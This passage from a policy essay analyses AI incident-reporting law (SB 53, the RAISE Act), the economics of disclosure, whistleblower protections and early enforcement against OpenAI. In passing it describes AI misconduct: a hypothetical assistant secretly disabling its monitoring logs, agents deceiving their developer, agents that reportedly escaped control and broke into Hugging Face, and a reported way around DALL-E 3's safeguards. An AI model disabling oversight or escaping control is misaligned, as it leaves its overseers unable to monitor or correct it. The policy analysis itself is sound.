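California law could require a developer to report a different flaw even if it harmed no one. If the assistant had secretly switched off the logs its developer used to monitor it, the developer would have to decide whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to make that judgment and has an obvious interest in finding no such risk.

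The threshold for reporting is high even for real incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 probably required a report only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader because it also covered critical failures of a developer's controls that gave clear evidence of increased danger, even if nobody was hurt.

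California's 15-day deadline also starts when the developer discovers an incident. A company that never notices a break-in therefore has no duty to report it, and one that takes three months to notice still has another 15 days to do so.

### Whether compulsory disclosure discourages testing

A stricter law could require developers to disclose every serious flaw they find. The main objection is that developers might then stop looking for flaws. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this argument in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). It follows from the same reasoning as unravelling.

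In the earlier example of developers whose safety scores range from 0 to 100, suppose that testing is free. If developers may hide their results, they test and publish because buyers are suspicious of silence. If a law requires anyone who tests to publish the result, buyers know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they assume it has the average score of 50. A developer then gains nothing on average by testing, and if tests cost money it has a reason not to run them.

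Polinsky and Shavell's 2012 paper describes the resulting trade-off. Compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of the information companies already have, but voluntary disclosure encourages companies to learn more because they can withhold bad news. Either rule could be better overall. Friehe and Schulte (2026), whom Ding cites, also study how the two rules affect companies' decisions to test.

Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw. Repairing the flaw would save the developer $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The test therefore earns the developer an average of $4 million (0.2 × 30 − 2). If the law requires the developer to disclose any flaw it finds, and disclosure costs $25 million, the same test loses an average of $1 million (0.2 × (30 − 25) − 2). The developer won't run the test, and any flaw will stay in the product. Any disclosure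 cost above $20 million would have the same effect.

A government could make the test compulsory, but it would have to specify what counts as a test. The developer in the example could run a weak test that costs $200,000 and has a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw. It would lose only $150,000 on average by doing so, so it would prefer the weak test to the good one. Current rules have this problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that SB 53 and the EU code both call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined, and that experts disagree on which methods are best.

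Courts or regulators could instead penalize developers for failing to run reasonable tests. Suppose an undiscovered flaw has a 50 percent chance of later becoming public, at which point the developer must pay the penalty. A developer that skipped the test would then pay 10 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.5), so a penalty above $10 million would make the test worthwhile again. Strict liability would remove the advantage of not knowing about a flaw as well as the advantage of staying silent about one.

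Confidential reporting reduces the cost of disclosure itself. If telling a regulator in private costs the developer $5 million instead of $25 million, the developer gains an average of $3 million from the test. Ding's model also supports confidentiality when the finding is a dangerous capability. In the earlier example, a law requiring every laboratory to publish would lead the rival to accelerate after every warning, instead of after 28.6 percent of them, because advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent.

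Confidentiality alone may not reassure a developer that fears the regulator. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to other state agencies, and it doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence against the company that sent it. American aviation offers more protection. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them. The regulator also waives penalties for many unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. AI regulators could offer similar protection to a company that finds, reports and repairs a flaw promptly, while still punishing companies that hide flaws.

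The objection is therefore much stronger against a law requiring public disclosure of every flaw than against current laws. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, and its exception for tests designed to provoke deception protects the developers that look hardest for deception. But the exception also means that regulators may never learn what such tests find.

### Employees as finders

Employees can find flaws that outsiders can't, and they know which warnings managers have ignored. They also have more to lose than most outsiders who find flaws. An employee with $4 million in company shares loses $200,000 if her disclosure cuts the share price by 5 percent, and she may forfeit further shares if the company fires her.

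The case of Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, shows how an internal report can stall. In December 2023 Jones found what he considered a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its products. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI to withdraw the model, but deleted it after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general.

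That March, Jones also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. He said that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, produced violent and sexual images, and that the company had refused to withdraw it or add suitable warnings. OpenAI maintained that the technique he had reported did not bypass its safety systems. After months of internal complaints, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had cited within days of the news coverage. This supports the view that publicity gets results, although Microsoft had other critics too.

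SB 53's protections would not have covered Jones. They apply only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and he had tested Copilot Designer in his own time. His complaint also concerned offensive images, whereas the law protects reports of catastrophic danger or of violations of SB 53 itself. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed eligibility.

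SB 53 gives covered employees strong protection. An employee can report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over it, and the company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop her. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee every month and share reports with directors every quarter. The law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, as OpenAI employees did over the wiki incident.

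Other Californian employees can still rely on an older state law, but it protects them only if they report something they reasonably believe is illegal. An engineer who discovers the email leak before anyone has exploited it may have found a serious danger that breaks no law, so neither law clearly protects her if she reports it to the state.

New York's general whistleblower law also covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The RAISE Act adds no protection of its own. The original bill would have barred developers from firing employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but legislators dropped that provision before passing the bill. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected workers who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former staff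 as well as employees, and sometimes protects people who go public, for instance after the authorities have failed to act.

US securities law may offer employees the strongest financial incentive to report flaws. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. An employee could qualify by showing that her company had misled investors about a flaw, which is more realistic now that leading developers are selling shares to the public. She would get nothing for reporting a flaw if the company had not misled investors about it.

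Companies have also changed their own rules, usually after criticism. In May 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could lose their shares for disparaging the company, and later that year it published a policy for raising concerns. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the policy and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Such promises make it easier to speak up, but an employee who believes her company has broken one may still have to sue.

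### Enforcement so far

The clearest public accusation under SB 53 is that OpenAI broke its own promises. In May 2026, the company promised in a published framework to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges at least three violations. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and had tested the models under a separate safety framework.

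If the allegation is right, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million for three violations, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The dispute also exposes a weakness in the law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said of AI companies in Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer that never promised to use risk tiers couldn't have broken that promise, so strict enforcement may encourage companies to promise less.

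California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents, after serving a subpoena in September. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws can apply to misleading statements and dangerous conduct even when nobody has died. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and stonewalled the investigation by supplying little beyond public information and redacted messages.

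The complaint provides a rare measure of how much a developer leaves undisclosed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the two counts use the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents. Many of the others may have been minor, and the allegation has not yet been tested in court. Without the investigation, nobody outside the company could have estimated the share even roughly.

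OpenAI rejects the claim that it hides its failures. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's technical reports, the independent review, stronger safeguards and its new framework for misaligned behavior, and said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI has published more about its failures than any law clearly required, but it published much of that after outsiders had exposed the break-in and the wiki incident.

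Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, they could reach $2.5 billion per defendant. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could affect the company more than SB 53's fines.

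Other states have sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued first, in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Boone reports that at least eight states were suing the company by mid-November. In October OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. If these cases reach the stage where lawyers can demand internal documents, those documents may show what employees reported and what managers did about it.

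In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November, Public Citizen and three other private groups asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite reports that several of the companies were investigating thousands of incidents in which models had acted without human intervention. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the groups are suing under the same unfair competition law as Bonta.
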